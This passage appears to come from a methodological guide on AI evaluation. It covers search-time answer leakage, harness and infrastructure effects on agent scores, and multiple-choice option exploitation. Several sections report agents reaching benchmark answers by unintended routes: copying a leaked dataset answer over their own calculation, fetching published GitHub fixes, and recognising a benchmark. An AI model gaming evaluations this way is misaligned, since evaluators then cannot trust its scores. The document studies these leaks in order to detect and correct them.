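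Comparing scores from different testers is even riskier. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5 at 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, with 9% of the questions refused. If the firm counted refusals as wrong, the model was right on about 58% of the questions it answered, close to Anthropic's 57.8% without tools. Subtracting the firm's 53% from Anthropic's 63.8% with tools would give a tool gain of 10.8 points, instead of the 6.0 points between Anthropic's own two scores.

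### Answers met during a search

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the problem of search results that reveal a benchmark's answers. They tested three Perplexity search agents and checked whether the agents retrieved copies of the benchmarks from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Each agent did so for 80 to 86 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, or a little over 3%. In one case, an agent calculated its own answer, compared it with the one in the dataset and submitted the dataset's.

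The agents did better on these questions than on the others, but the questions might have been easier. To rule this out, Han and colleagues reran the same questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the whole score. Search as a whole added far more, roughly tripling the score of one agent, Sonar Deep Research.

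On the science benchmark GPQA, agents did no better on questions whose answers they had retrieved than on the rest. But blocking Hugging Face lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on the questions with retrieved answers, an effect that was visible only in the same-question comparison.

Agents can also find answers on other sites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, used a language model to check whether any page an agent opened gave direct evidence for the answer. They ran an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six medical benchmarks with search off and on. The last two columns combine their counts for all questions on which the agent came across the answer.

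| Benchmark | Questions | Search off | Search on | Answer found | Correct when found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 89.0% | 91.3% | 34 (2.7%) | 97% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 92.0% | 94.9% | 42 (7.7%) | 98% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 72.5% | 87.3% | 507 (24.3%) | 95% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 28.5% | 40.6% | 23 (0.9%) | 74% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 3 (2.0%) | 100% |
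| Medbullets | 298 | 73.2% | 76.2% | 9 (3.0%) | 89% |

MedMCQA is an older benchmark taken from medical exams, and many websites reproduce its questions. The agent got 95% right when its search had found the answer and about 85% right otherwise. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, finding answers accounted for about 2.4 of the 14.9 points that search added. The true figure may be higher, because an agent probably searches longer on harder questions and so finds more of their answers.

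Wang and colleagues say that contamination inflated the score on Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. This seems to be the gap between the agent's 24.8% overall and its 20.8% on questions for which no search result linked to a benchmark or exam site. But such a link doesn't necessarily reveal an answer. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could account for at most 2.0 of the 9.4 points that search added. The detector may have missed a few others, since on Medbullets it caught 83.3% of the cases human reviewers identified.

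A model may also find a leaked answer that it didn't need. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have raised its score by much.

### Answers in the test environment

A model may find an answer without searching the web. Many coding benchmarks use bugs that programmers have already fixed. If the evaluator copies a project with its full version history, the copy may include a later version that contains the fix, and the model can read it with a single command. The evaluator should delete everything that came after the bug report.

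Some benchmarks are designed to avoid this problem. Anthropic notes that DeepSWE's 113 software tasks were written from scratch. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild an open-source program from its documentation and a compiled copy. The rules forbid tools that turn the compiled program back into source code. They also forbid internet access, because the model could otherwise download the original code.

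### When a model recognises the benchmark

A model that recognises a benchmark can use the benchmark's name to search for the answers. Anthropic discusses this as "eval awareness" in a post about Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of web research. When Anthropic corrected the scores, an improved detector flagged three more cases in the best single-agent run where the model had reached the answer by an unintended route. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered that run's score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

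In a run with several agents working together, the detector flagged 11 cases. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and eight of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it nearly four times as much. Rerunning the problems gives a better estimate of what the leaks added, but each was retried only once, so some of the three failures may have been bad luck.

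Recognising a benchmark doesn't by itself raise a score. Wang and colleagues found that on five of the six benchmarks, once an agent's search results had included links to benchmark or exam sites, it was less likely to reach a correct answer at each later step. This is probably because hard questions lead to longer searches. After the agent had read the answer itself, it was 2.2 to 8.9 times as likely to reach a correct answer at each later step. The links are also weak evidence of recognition, since an ordinary query about symptoms can bring up an exam-preparation site.

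### Checking a tool gain

The evaluator should begin by running the model without tools on the same questions, with the same effort setting, token budget and grader. If the model had several tools, a run with code but no search helps separate the benefit of calculation from that of looking up facts. Counting the questions the model solved only with tools and those it solved only without them is also useful, because a small net gain can hide many changes in both directions.

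The next run restores the tools but blocks known sources of answers, as Anthropic did for Humanity's Last Exam. No list of such sources is complete. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, other sites could still contain the questions. They also limited search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam were then lower than with unrestricted search but still well above scores without search. Some of the drop may come from losing useful newer pages rather than leaked answers.

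Date limits are unreliable too. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested them in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using questions that ask a model to "forecast" events that have already happened. Despite the filter, at least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A model's forecasts had a Brier score (a measure of error) of 0.10 with the leaky pages and 0.24 without leaks. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 on the usual scale for yes-or-no questions, so most of the model's apparent skill came from the leaks.

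A fixed collection of documents, as in BrowseComp-Plus, gives more control than filters, but the evaluator still has to check the documents for answers. Valyu, a commercial research agent that seems to search curated sources, retrieved no leaked answers on the 100 MedQA questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the medical database PubMed, Wang and colleagues found a leakage rate of 78%.

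The evaluator should then read transcripts of correct answers, including the pages the model opened, since a model may not mention where it got an answer. If there are too many to read, a random sample can put an upper limit on the share of answers that were copied. If none of 60 sampled transcripts shows a copied answer, the true share could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. Some wrong answers are also worth reading because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, you can't tell from a score alone whether the model failed or the environment did, for example because a search service returned nothing. Many commercial agents show only their final report and a list of sources, so outsiders can't fully audit them.

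Finally, the evaluator can give the same tools to a much weaker model, just as one can give it the same long prompt or large token budget. If the weaker model gains as much, the tools may be supplying the answers. But the Chartography results show that equal gains can also occur when a tool makes a difficult step easy, so the evaluator has to read the transcripts to tell which explanation is right.

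### Dividing a gain: a constructed example

The following numbers are invented. A model takes a test of 500 chemistry questions under four conditions:

| Condition | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 250 | 50% |
| Code only | 275 | 55% |
| Code and open search | 325 | 65% |
| Code and search, known answer sources blocked | 310 | 62% |

The total gain from tools is 15 points, and blocking the known sources removes three of them. The evaluator then reads the 310 transcripts of correct answers from the blocked run and finds ten in which the model copied the answer from a forum that hadn't been blocked. With the forum blocked too, the model still solves six of those ten, so four more questions depended on copied answers.

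This leaves 306 correct answers, or 61.2%. Finding leaked answers accounts for 3.8 of the 15 points, and legitimate tool use accounts for the other 11.2, with 5.0 from code alone and 6.2 from adding search. A much weaker model gains only four points from the same tools with the leaks blocked, so using them well seems to require some knowledge of chemistry.

The division is approximate. Suppose the model solved 40 questions only with open search and 25 only with the known sources blocked. The difference is 15 questions, with a standard error of about √65, or 8 questions. The three-point drop from blocking therefore has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the evaluator should repeat both runs before relying on it.

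The 61.2% score is the right one for claims about how well the model does chemistry with a computer and a library, and the 50% score is right for claims about how well it does chemistry unaided. The 65% score shows only how well the model does on this test while the test's answers are online.

### Looking things up is part of the job

Good chemists and doctors look things up all the time, which is a good reason to give models search tools. But Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents mainly on benchmarks designed to test how well they find information, such as BrowseComp, rather than on exams that mostly test knowledge and reasoning.

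But the objection doesn't justify counting copied benchmark answers. A doctor can look up a drug's side effects, but no website lists the correct diagnosis for a new patient. Han and colleagues define a search result as contaminating if it derives from the test itself and therefore gives clues to the answer. Such a page exists only because someone made the benchmark, so it can't help with real work.

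This definition may miss some pages that a cautious evaluator would want to exclude. Many medical benchmarks reuse exam questions that may have been on study sites before the benchmark existed. Wang and colleagues count any page that contains both the question and its answer. In one of their examples, the agent took its answer from Chegg, a homework-help site. Their broader definition is better for a claim about diagnosing patients, because a patient's case won't be on Chegg. A copied answer counts for only a few claims, such as the claim that an assistant can help students with common exam questions, where finding the Chegg page is useful.

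PubMedQA is harder to classify. Its questions come from research articles, and its standard format gives the model the article's abstract to read. An agent that finds the article by searching has done part of what a researcher would do to answer the same question. The agent's score is reasonable evidence that it can find and read a relevant study, but poor evidence that it could predict the result of an unpublished one.

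## Comparing models across agent harnesses

A harness provides a model's tools and also manages its work in other ways, so two evaluators can run the same model on the same tasks and get different scores. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, a standard harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites both scores and adds that the six leading models are within 4.9 points of each other when all of them run in SEAL. A reader who compares Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with a rival in SEAL could easily credit the model for an advantage that came from the harness.

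### How a harness changes a score

Context handling matters most when the context window is tight. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tested a rule that shortens old tool results once the window starts to fill. The rule produced large gains when space was limited but made little difference on two standard coding benchmarks when there was plenty of room.

Tool definitions take up space too, and a long list gives the model more chances to pick the wrong tool. Zhang and colleagues cite a report from the software company Vercel that its agent's success rate on the company's own tasks rose from 80% to 100% after engineers cut its tools from 15 to two.

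Without retries, a temporary fault such as a network timeout can end a model's attempt at a task. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes a similar problem with replies that are cut off. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reached the reply length limit, and the open-source harness OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue after that. The model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in two other harnesses.

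Self-checks can catch an edit that failed or a test command that tested nothing. Stopping rules affect how a run fails. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran the same two models in three open-source harnesses, with 100 runs per harness. In OpenHands-SDK, 14 runs ended with a plausible but wrong solution, compared with none in Goose or OpenCode. Runs in OpenCode timed out more often.

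A more elaborate harness isn't always better. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) used 58 chains of coding requests to compare three harnesses with mini-swe-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. Across four models, none of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable gain over mini-swe-agent, and five showed a reliable loss.

### A three-by-three experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses they designed. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, and ran every combination twice with a 50-step limit.

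The minimal harness passes the model its whole history and raw error messages, and doesn't retry failed tool calls. The improved harness compresses the history to about 32,000 tokens, offers fewer tools, explains errors in a fixed format and retries failed calls. The full harness adds a self-check at every step, looks for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs.

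| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

In the minimal harness, models often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or broke something that had worked. The full harness warned them about failed edits and incomplete fixes before they submitted. All three models used fewer tokens in the full harness, so a bigger token budget doesn't explain the gain.

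To see how much of the variation comes from each source, we can split every score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

GPT-5.4 averages 0.9 points above the overall average of 58.1, and the minimal harness averages 4.9 points below it. Adding these effects gives an expected score of 54.1 for GPT-5.4 in the minimal harness. The actual score was 55.0, so the interaction, the part specific to this combination, is 0.9 points. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits scores the same way but adds a term for variation between repeated runs.

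The variance from each source is the average of its squared effects:

- Harness: (4.94² + 0.11² + 5.06²) / 3 = 16.7 squared points
- Model: (0.06² + 0.89² + 0.94²) / 3 = 0.6 squared points
- Interaction, over all nine combinations: 1.8 squared points

The harness therefore accounts for about 88% of the variance in this table.

Zhang and colleagues instead report a ratio of 7.8, which is the average variance across harnesses for a fixed model divided by the average variance across models for a fixed harness. Both averages include the interaction, so the ratio is (16.67 + 1.81) / (0.56 + 1.81). Without the interaction, it would be about 30.

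### How much could be chance

With 100 tasks, the differences between the models may be sampling error. If two equally good models disagree on 15 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √15, or 3.9 points. The largest gap between two models in the same harness was 5.0 points, so another 100 tasks could easily have ranked the models differently. GLM-5.1's gain of 13 points from the minimal to the full harness is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

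The ranking reversals are also weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and found that the leader changed in six of the nine cases. If the models were equally good and luck alone decided the order in each harness, the expected number would be 4.5, and the most that three models and three harnesses allow is six. Two of the six reversals also depend on Kimi K2.6's lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness, which was half a point, or one success in 200 attempts.

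The repeated runs don't settle the matter. The two runs differed by at most one point in all nine combinations, which is surprisingly little. Liu and Han cite a study in which the scores from ten runs of the same setup on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified spread by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and results on only 100 tasks should vary more. Even if runs on the same 100 tasks were perfectly stable, they would not show how the models compare on other tasks.

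### Why the ratio is not a constant

Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal leaderboard scores (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and designed the harnesses to differ. This suits their question, which is whether the harness can matter more than the choice between similar models, and they don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 applies elsewhere. The ratio would fall to about 0.2 if we added a hypothetical fourth model that scored 20 points below the others' average in every harness, and to 3.3 if we instead dropped the minimal harness from the original grid.

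*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) has nearly the opposite design. It compares GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, whose abilities differ widely, in two fairly simple harnesses. Reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for far more of the explained variance than the harness did.

The next table adds four studies. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the model had a larger effect than the harness. *DeltaScience* (2026), which uses scientific problems, found the opposite. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), which analyses entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard, found that the two effects were about the same size. The studies use different units, so figures are comparable only within a row.

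| Study | Effect of the model | Effect of the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2.5 to 5.0 points | 8.5 to 13.0 points |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | 41.4% of explained variance | 1.5% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 2.7% of variance | 0.3% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | Range 5.2 times the harness range | Range of 1, for comparison |
| *DeltaScience* | 5.1 to 6.0 points | 11.0 points |
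| *Coding Agents Have Converged* | Median range of 12.0 points | Median range of 15.6 points |

On the SWE-bench leaderboard, the median range was slightly larger for harnesses than for models. But when the study estimated both effects together, model effects spanned 47.9 points and harness effects spanned 37.6. The leaderboard figures are also noisy. When developers submitted the same model in the same harness more than once, the results differed by a median of 5.4 points.

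### Harnesses that people use

Few people would choose a harness as minimal as the one Zhang and colleagues used, so comparisons of existing products are more relevant to most buyers. Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 once on each of 50 command-line tasks in three harnesses. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the other two harnesses. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. The 95% interval for MiniMax's eight-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points. Vats and Golev gave the harnesses nearly the same instructions, which may have narrowed the differences.

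The differences in token use were much larger. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, including tokens from failed runs. Goose's token count looks too low, although Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust. Goose's count for Qwen is about 750 tokens per turn, which would hardly cover the instructions and tool definitions, let alone the history. The count probably omits much of the text Goose resends. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK report tokens the same way, and OpenCode used only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many as OpenHands-SDK.

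Other studies found differences in cost or token use, though smaller than 40-fold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in a harness called Pi, while GLM-5.3's token use was about the same in every harness. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, and three to four times as much for another.

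In February 2026, METR tested whether commercial coding products would give longer time horizons than its own general harnesses. For Opus 4.5, it compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. For GPT-5, it compared OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and executes the one it rates highest. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

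The products faced a strong baseline, because preliminary tests suggested that METR had paired each model with the better of METR's two harnesses. The products are also mainly for people who check in as the agent works. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. METR considered whether Claude Code needed more tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed the preliminary result.

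Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that most harness comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the outcome on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of only 0.2 points across four models.

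On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, over two runs in each. This was the largest difference among 21 comparisons on a small set of tasks, so it may be partly luck. On the larger set, the data ruled out a difference of more than 3.2 points between any two harnesses for the same model.

### Large gaps on public leaderboards

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows much larger differences. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in SWE-Agent and 34% in the leaderboard's generalist harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini fell by nearly 48 points. SWE-Agent is designed for coding, whereas in the generalist harness, as Gundlach, Brown and colleagues explain, a model has to take every action by writing Python code. These gaps show how much an unsuitable harness can understate a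 model's capability, but they are a poor guide to how much scores would differ between two good harnesses.

In *The Harness Moves the Score*, Donahue (2026) collected 64 pairs of results for the same model in different harnesses, mostly from this leaderboard, and found a median gap of 15.6 points. For results from another source, Donahue compared each model's lowest and highest scores, so those gaps are larger than those between two typical harnesses. Each score is also a single snapshot, so some of the gap is noise.

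In one of Donahue's pairs, Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% in the CORE-Agent harness and 77.8% in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks on reproducing scientific results. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may gain an advantage by training its models inside Claude Code. But METR found no advantage when it tested the same model in Claude Code, so the explanation must also involve the tasks or the weakness of CORE-Agent.

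A harness can change scores a lot without changing how models rank, for example by adding 16 points to every model's score. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings agree across harnesses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.85, although Donahue's median gap there was about 16 points. It was lowest on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, at 0.15, although the median gap was only 8 points. The Online Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577, but the contrast shows why an evaluator who wants to rank models should look at how the harness effect varies between models as well as its average size.

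### Memory, processors and network access

The machine that runs the harness can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran the same model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different computing resources. Removing all limits on memory and processing power raised the score by 6 points compared with strictly enforcing the benchmark's recommended amounts.

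Tripling the resource allowance cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. With further increases, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra resources were helping models solve tasks. A memory limit can also favour one model over another. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing large software packages, which uses up the memory on a small machine, while others write the mathematics from scratch and can succeed on a small or large machine.

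On SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators documented and matched their setups.

Network access can have a much greater effect. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the agent's network access to everything except the model. Small mismatches matter too. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two harnesses gave the agent a different version of a programming tool from the one the grader used, which crashed the grader in 13 trials.

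### Using one fixed harness

An evaluator can compare models by running them all in one harness, running every model in each of several harnesses, or using a statistical model to combine results from many sources.

Testing every model in a single harness requires the fewest runs, with only one set for each new model. It removes differences in software from the comparison, but the ranking may hold only in that harness. This risk is greatest when a developer has trained a model for a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) checks for this by running the model in eight harness configurations.

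To find the most a model can do, Gundlach and colleagues suggest running it in several harnesses and taking the best result. As with effort settings, the evaluator should choose the harness using one set of tasks and report its score on a different set.

### Crossing models with harnesses

A crossed grid shows whether a lead holds in more than one harness. Suppose one company reports 62% for model A in harness X, and another reports 54% for model B in harness Y, on the same 400 tasks. An evaluator reruns both combinations, gets the same scores, and adds the two missing ones. These numbers are invented:

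| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 57% | 59.5% |
| Model B | 58% | 54% | 56.0% |
| Average | 60.0% | 55.5% | 57.75% |

The model accounts for 3.5 points of the eight-point gap between the published scores, and the harness accounts for the other 4.5. Harness X adds 5 points to model A and 4 to model B, so there is little sign that the harness's effect depends on the model.

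If 13% of tasks change their outcome between identical runs, as on Liu and Han's hard tasks, the model and harness effects each have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The one-point difference between the two harness gains has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The evaluator can conclude that model A is probably better on these tasks in these harnesses, but can't tell whether harness X suits model A especially well. A claim about other tasks needs a wider margin of error, since these standard errors cover only variation between runs.

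The main drawback is the number of runs required. Testing three models in three harnesses, twice each, means running the whole benchmark 18 times, and a small benchmark may still miss important differences. Liu and Han estimate that with 45 tasks, a test would detect a difference of a dozen points between harnesses only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

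### Estimating model and harness ability together

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted a method from human testing called item response theory. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ge and colleagues split the test-taker's ability into one number for the model and another for the harness:

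P(success) = σ(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ)

Here θₘ is the ability of model m, θₛ is the ability of harness s, and βⱼ is the difficulty of task j. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability. When combined ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

From public results on four coding benchmarks, Ge and colleagues estimated an ability of about 2.6 for Opus 4.5, −0.7 for Claude Code and 0.8 for another harness, ForgeCode. On a task of difficulty 0.4, about the average for SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.5 would have an 82% chance of success in Claude Code and a 95% chance in ForgeCode. On a task of difficulty 2.9, the average for a much harder benchmark called GSO, the chances would be 27% and 62%. The same difference in harness ability therefore adds 13 percentage points on the first task and 35 on the second. A harness may seem to help one model more than another only because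 the first model's score was further from 100%.

This method's advantage is that it can use leaderboards on which nobody has tested every combination of model and harness. It also predicted results for new combinations fairly well. For pairs of one successful and one failed run on SWE-bench Verified, it assigned the successful run a higher probability of success 93% of the time. But a baseline that used only how often other agents had solved each task did so 85% of the time, so much of the method's accuracy comes from information about task difficulty.

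The equation has no interaction term, so it assumes that a harness adds the same amount of ability to every model. Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models for specialised harnesses. The method also can't distinguish a good harness from a good match with the model for the 46 of 72 harnesses that appear only once in the data. Claude Code ranks 65th of the 72 based only on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but it had a large advantage on CORE-Bench Hard, so one number is probably not enough to describe a harness across different kinds of task.

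For choosing between two models, testing both repeatedly in each of a few harnesses is more reliable than using estimates from leaderboards. The statistical model is more useful for surveying many systems when testing every combination of model and harness is impractical.

### When the harness solves the problem

None of these designs shows how much of the task a harness performs for the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The tests covered theory of mind, the ability to work out what people in a story believe or want. The strong models received 5% of the questions with their answers and could write any kind of software. GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% without a harness and 91.2% with the best one. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a harness.

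In many cases, the harness answered the question itself. Many answers on the BigToM test depend on whether a character saw something change, which a program can often find in the text. In the runs for which Qian and colleagues had records, code or fixed rules answered an average of about 94% of BigToM questions and about 36% of questions on MuMA-ToM, which involves freer dialogue. In one harness written by Claude Opus 4.7, code or rules answered every question on all four tests, with 87.9% accuracy. That score is evidence of how well Opus 4.7 can write a program for these tests, but it shows almost nothing about GPT-5.4-mini.

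Qian and colleagues argue that harnesses mainly help a weak model use abilities it already has. This is plausible when a harness corrects the format of an answer or breaks a question into steps. It doesn't fit questions answered by code, because the program performs the step that the test is meant to measure. The extra structure can also lower a stronger model's scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved on average with a harness but did worse in 9 of 20 comparisons, mostly on tests where it already scored well without one.

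The harness's work counts when the claim is about the whole system. To support a claim about the model, the evaluator should record how many answers the harness produces without the model, then run the same harness with a much weaker model or random replies instead. If the score hardly falls, most of it comes from the harness.

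## Checking whether the answer options give the answer away

A multiple-choice test shows the model the correct answer along with several wrong ones. The model can sometimes pick the correct one without the reasoning the question was meant to test, so its score may overstate how well it would do if it had to produce the answer itself.

### How options help

Suppose a question asks for the positive solution of x² + 3x = 70 and offers 5, 7, 9 and 12. A model that can't solve the equation can try each number and find that 7 works. It can also rule out 9 and 12, whose squares are above 70, and guess between the other two. If it miscalculates the answer as 6.8, it can choose the nearest option.

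Models can sometimes find the right answer without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only the options of a school science question: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It chose the engine as the only thing that doesn't belong in a kitchen. That was the right answer because the hidden question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers changed the engine to a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong.

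A model can also guess the missing question from the options. If the options are to repeat an experiment, do it faster, use a bigger beaker, or copy a friend's result, the question is probably about getting reliable results.

### The exploitation measure

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and presented the items in five ways. In the first three, the model saw the question with its options, the question alone, or the options alone. In the fourth, it reasoned about the question before seeing the options. In the fifth, "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

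They define exploitation as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

Here A_MC is the accuracy with options, A_FT is the accuracy with free answers, and k is the number of options. A model that got the same questions right as it does with free answers, and guessed at random on the rest, would score A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k with options. E is A_MC minus this score.

For example, if a model scores 60% without options, guessing among four options on the other 40% of questions should add 10 points, for an expected score of 70%. If the model scores 90% with options, E is 0.20, or 20 points more than its score without options and blind guessing can explain.

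Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Raman and colleagues report even larger gaps for reasoning models, which always write a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o3 must be an exception, since it scored 77% without options and so could gain at most 23 points. With four options, its E could be at most 0.17. A low E for a strong model may therefore only mean that the model had little room to improve.

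Choosing the option nearest to a wrong result explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model needed the options to succeed. Scores better predicted free-answer performance when models had to finish reasoning before seeing the options and then reply with a single letter. This doesn't work for a model whose reasoning can't be switched off, because it will reason again once the options appear.

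### Results for newer models

In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 670 atmospheric science problems, once with four answer options and once without. Without the options, the models had to write a program that calculated the answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) makes a similar comparison on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. The table gives E, calculated from the published scores.

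| Test | Model | With options | Without options | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric science | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 61.9% | 0.23 |
| Atmospheric science | GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 80.1% | 53.0% | 0.15 |
| Atmospheric science | DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 45.8% | 0.29 |
| GPQA Diamond | Best of 11 models | 91% | 77% | 0.08 |
| GPQA Diamond | Average of 11 models | 66% | 51% | 0.03 |

On GPQA Diamond, the average model scored 15 points higher with answer options, but random guessing would account for about 12 of those points. The raw gap is therefore much larger than the gain from exploiting the options.

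The atmospheric science gaps are harder to explain away. The scores without options already count any answer within 20% of the key as correct, so small numerical errors contribute little to the gaps. Faulty answer keys account for some of the gap. Ran and colleagues found problems in 19 of the 67 templates behind the questions. When the key is wrong, a model that calculates correctly loses points, but one that picks the nearest option may not. Without those templates, E was between 0.09 and 0.20 across the six models they compared. Some of the remaining gap comes from multi-part problems, where one correct letter could earn full credit even though the model's program got a part wrong.

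### What an options-only score measures

In Raman and colleagues' options-only test, every reasoning model beat every non-reasoning model. The best, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance. These results don't necessarily mean that reasoning makes models better at test-taking tricks.

Balepur and colleagues challenge that conclusion. They tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, with and without reasoning, which gave 36 comparisons. Reasoning raised options-only accuracy in 15 of them. When the models could also see the question, reasoning raised accuracy significantly in 25. (This figure is from the results section, which states the statistical test. The introduction gives 27 without explaining the difference.) Reasoning therefore helped more often when the models could see the question. Longer reasoning improved GPT-5 Mini's options-only score only slightly.

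The researchers then read 180 transcripts from three models that had seen only the answer options. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. On ARC, the school science benchmark, the models' guesses at the question matched the real one 83% of the time when they answered correctly and 9% of the time when they answered incorrectly.

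These transcripts are informative but not conclusive. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, although the transcripts passed several checks for this. The researchers also can't rule out that the models remembered some questions from training. The line between shallow and legitimate strategies is debatable too. The researchers count "naming properties" of the options as legitimate, but their example, a model noticing that three of the four options are non-renewable resources, is very close to looking for the odd one out.

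Options-only accuracy therefore doesn't directly measure what Messick called artifice. A high score may come from knowledge of the subject, and it doesn't show that the model takes shortcuts when it can read the question. Balepur and colleagues found that when models could read the question, shallow cues usually appeared in their reasoning after they had solved the problem. A low score doesn't rule out test-taking strategies. A model can't tell which of 5, 7, 9 and 12 is correct from the options alone, but once it has the equation, it can try each number instead of solving for the answer.

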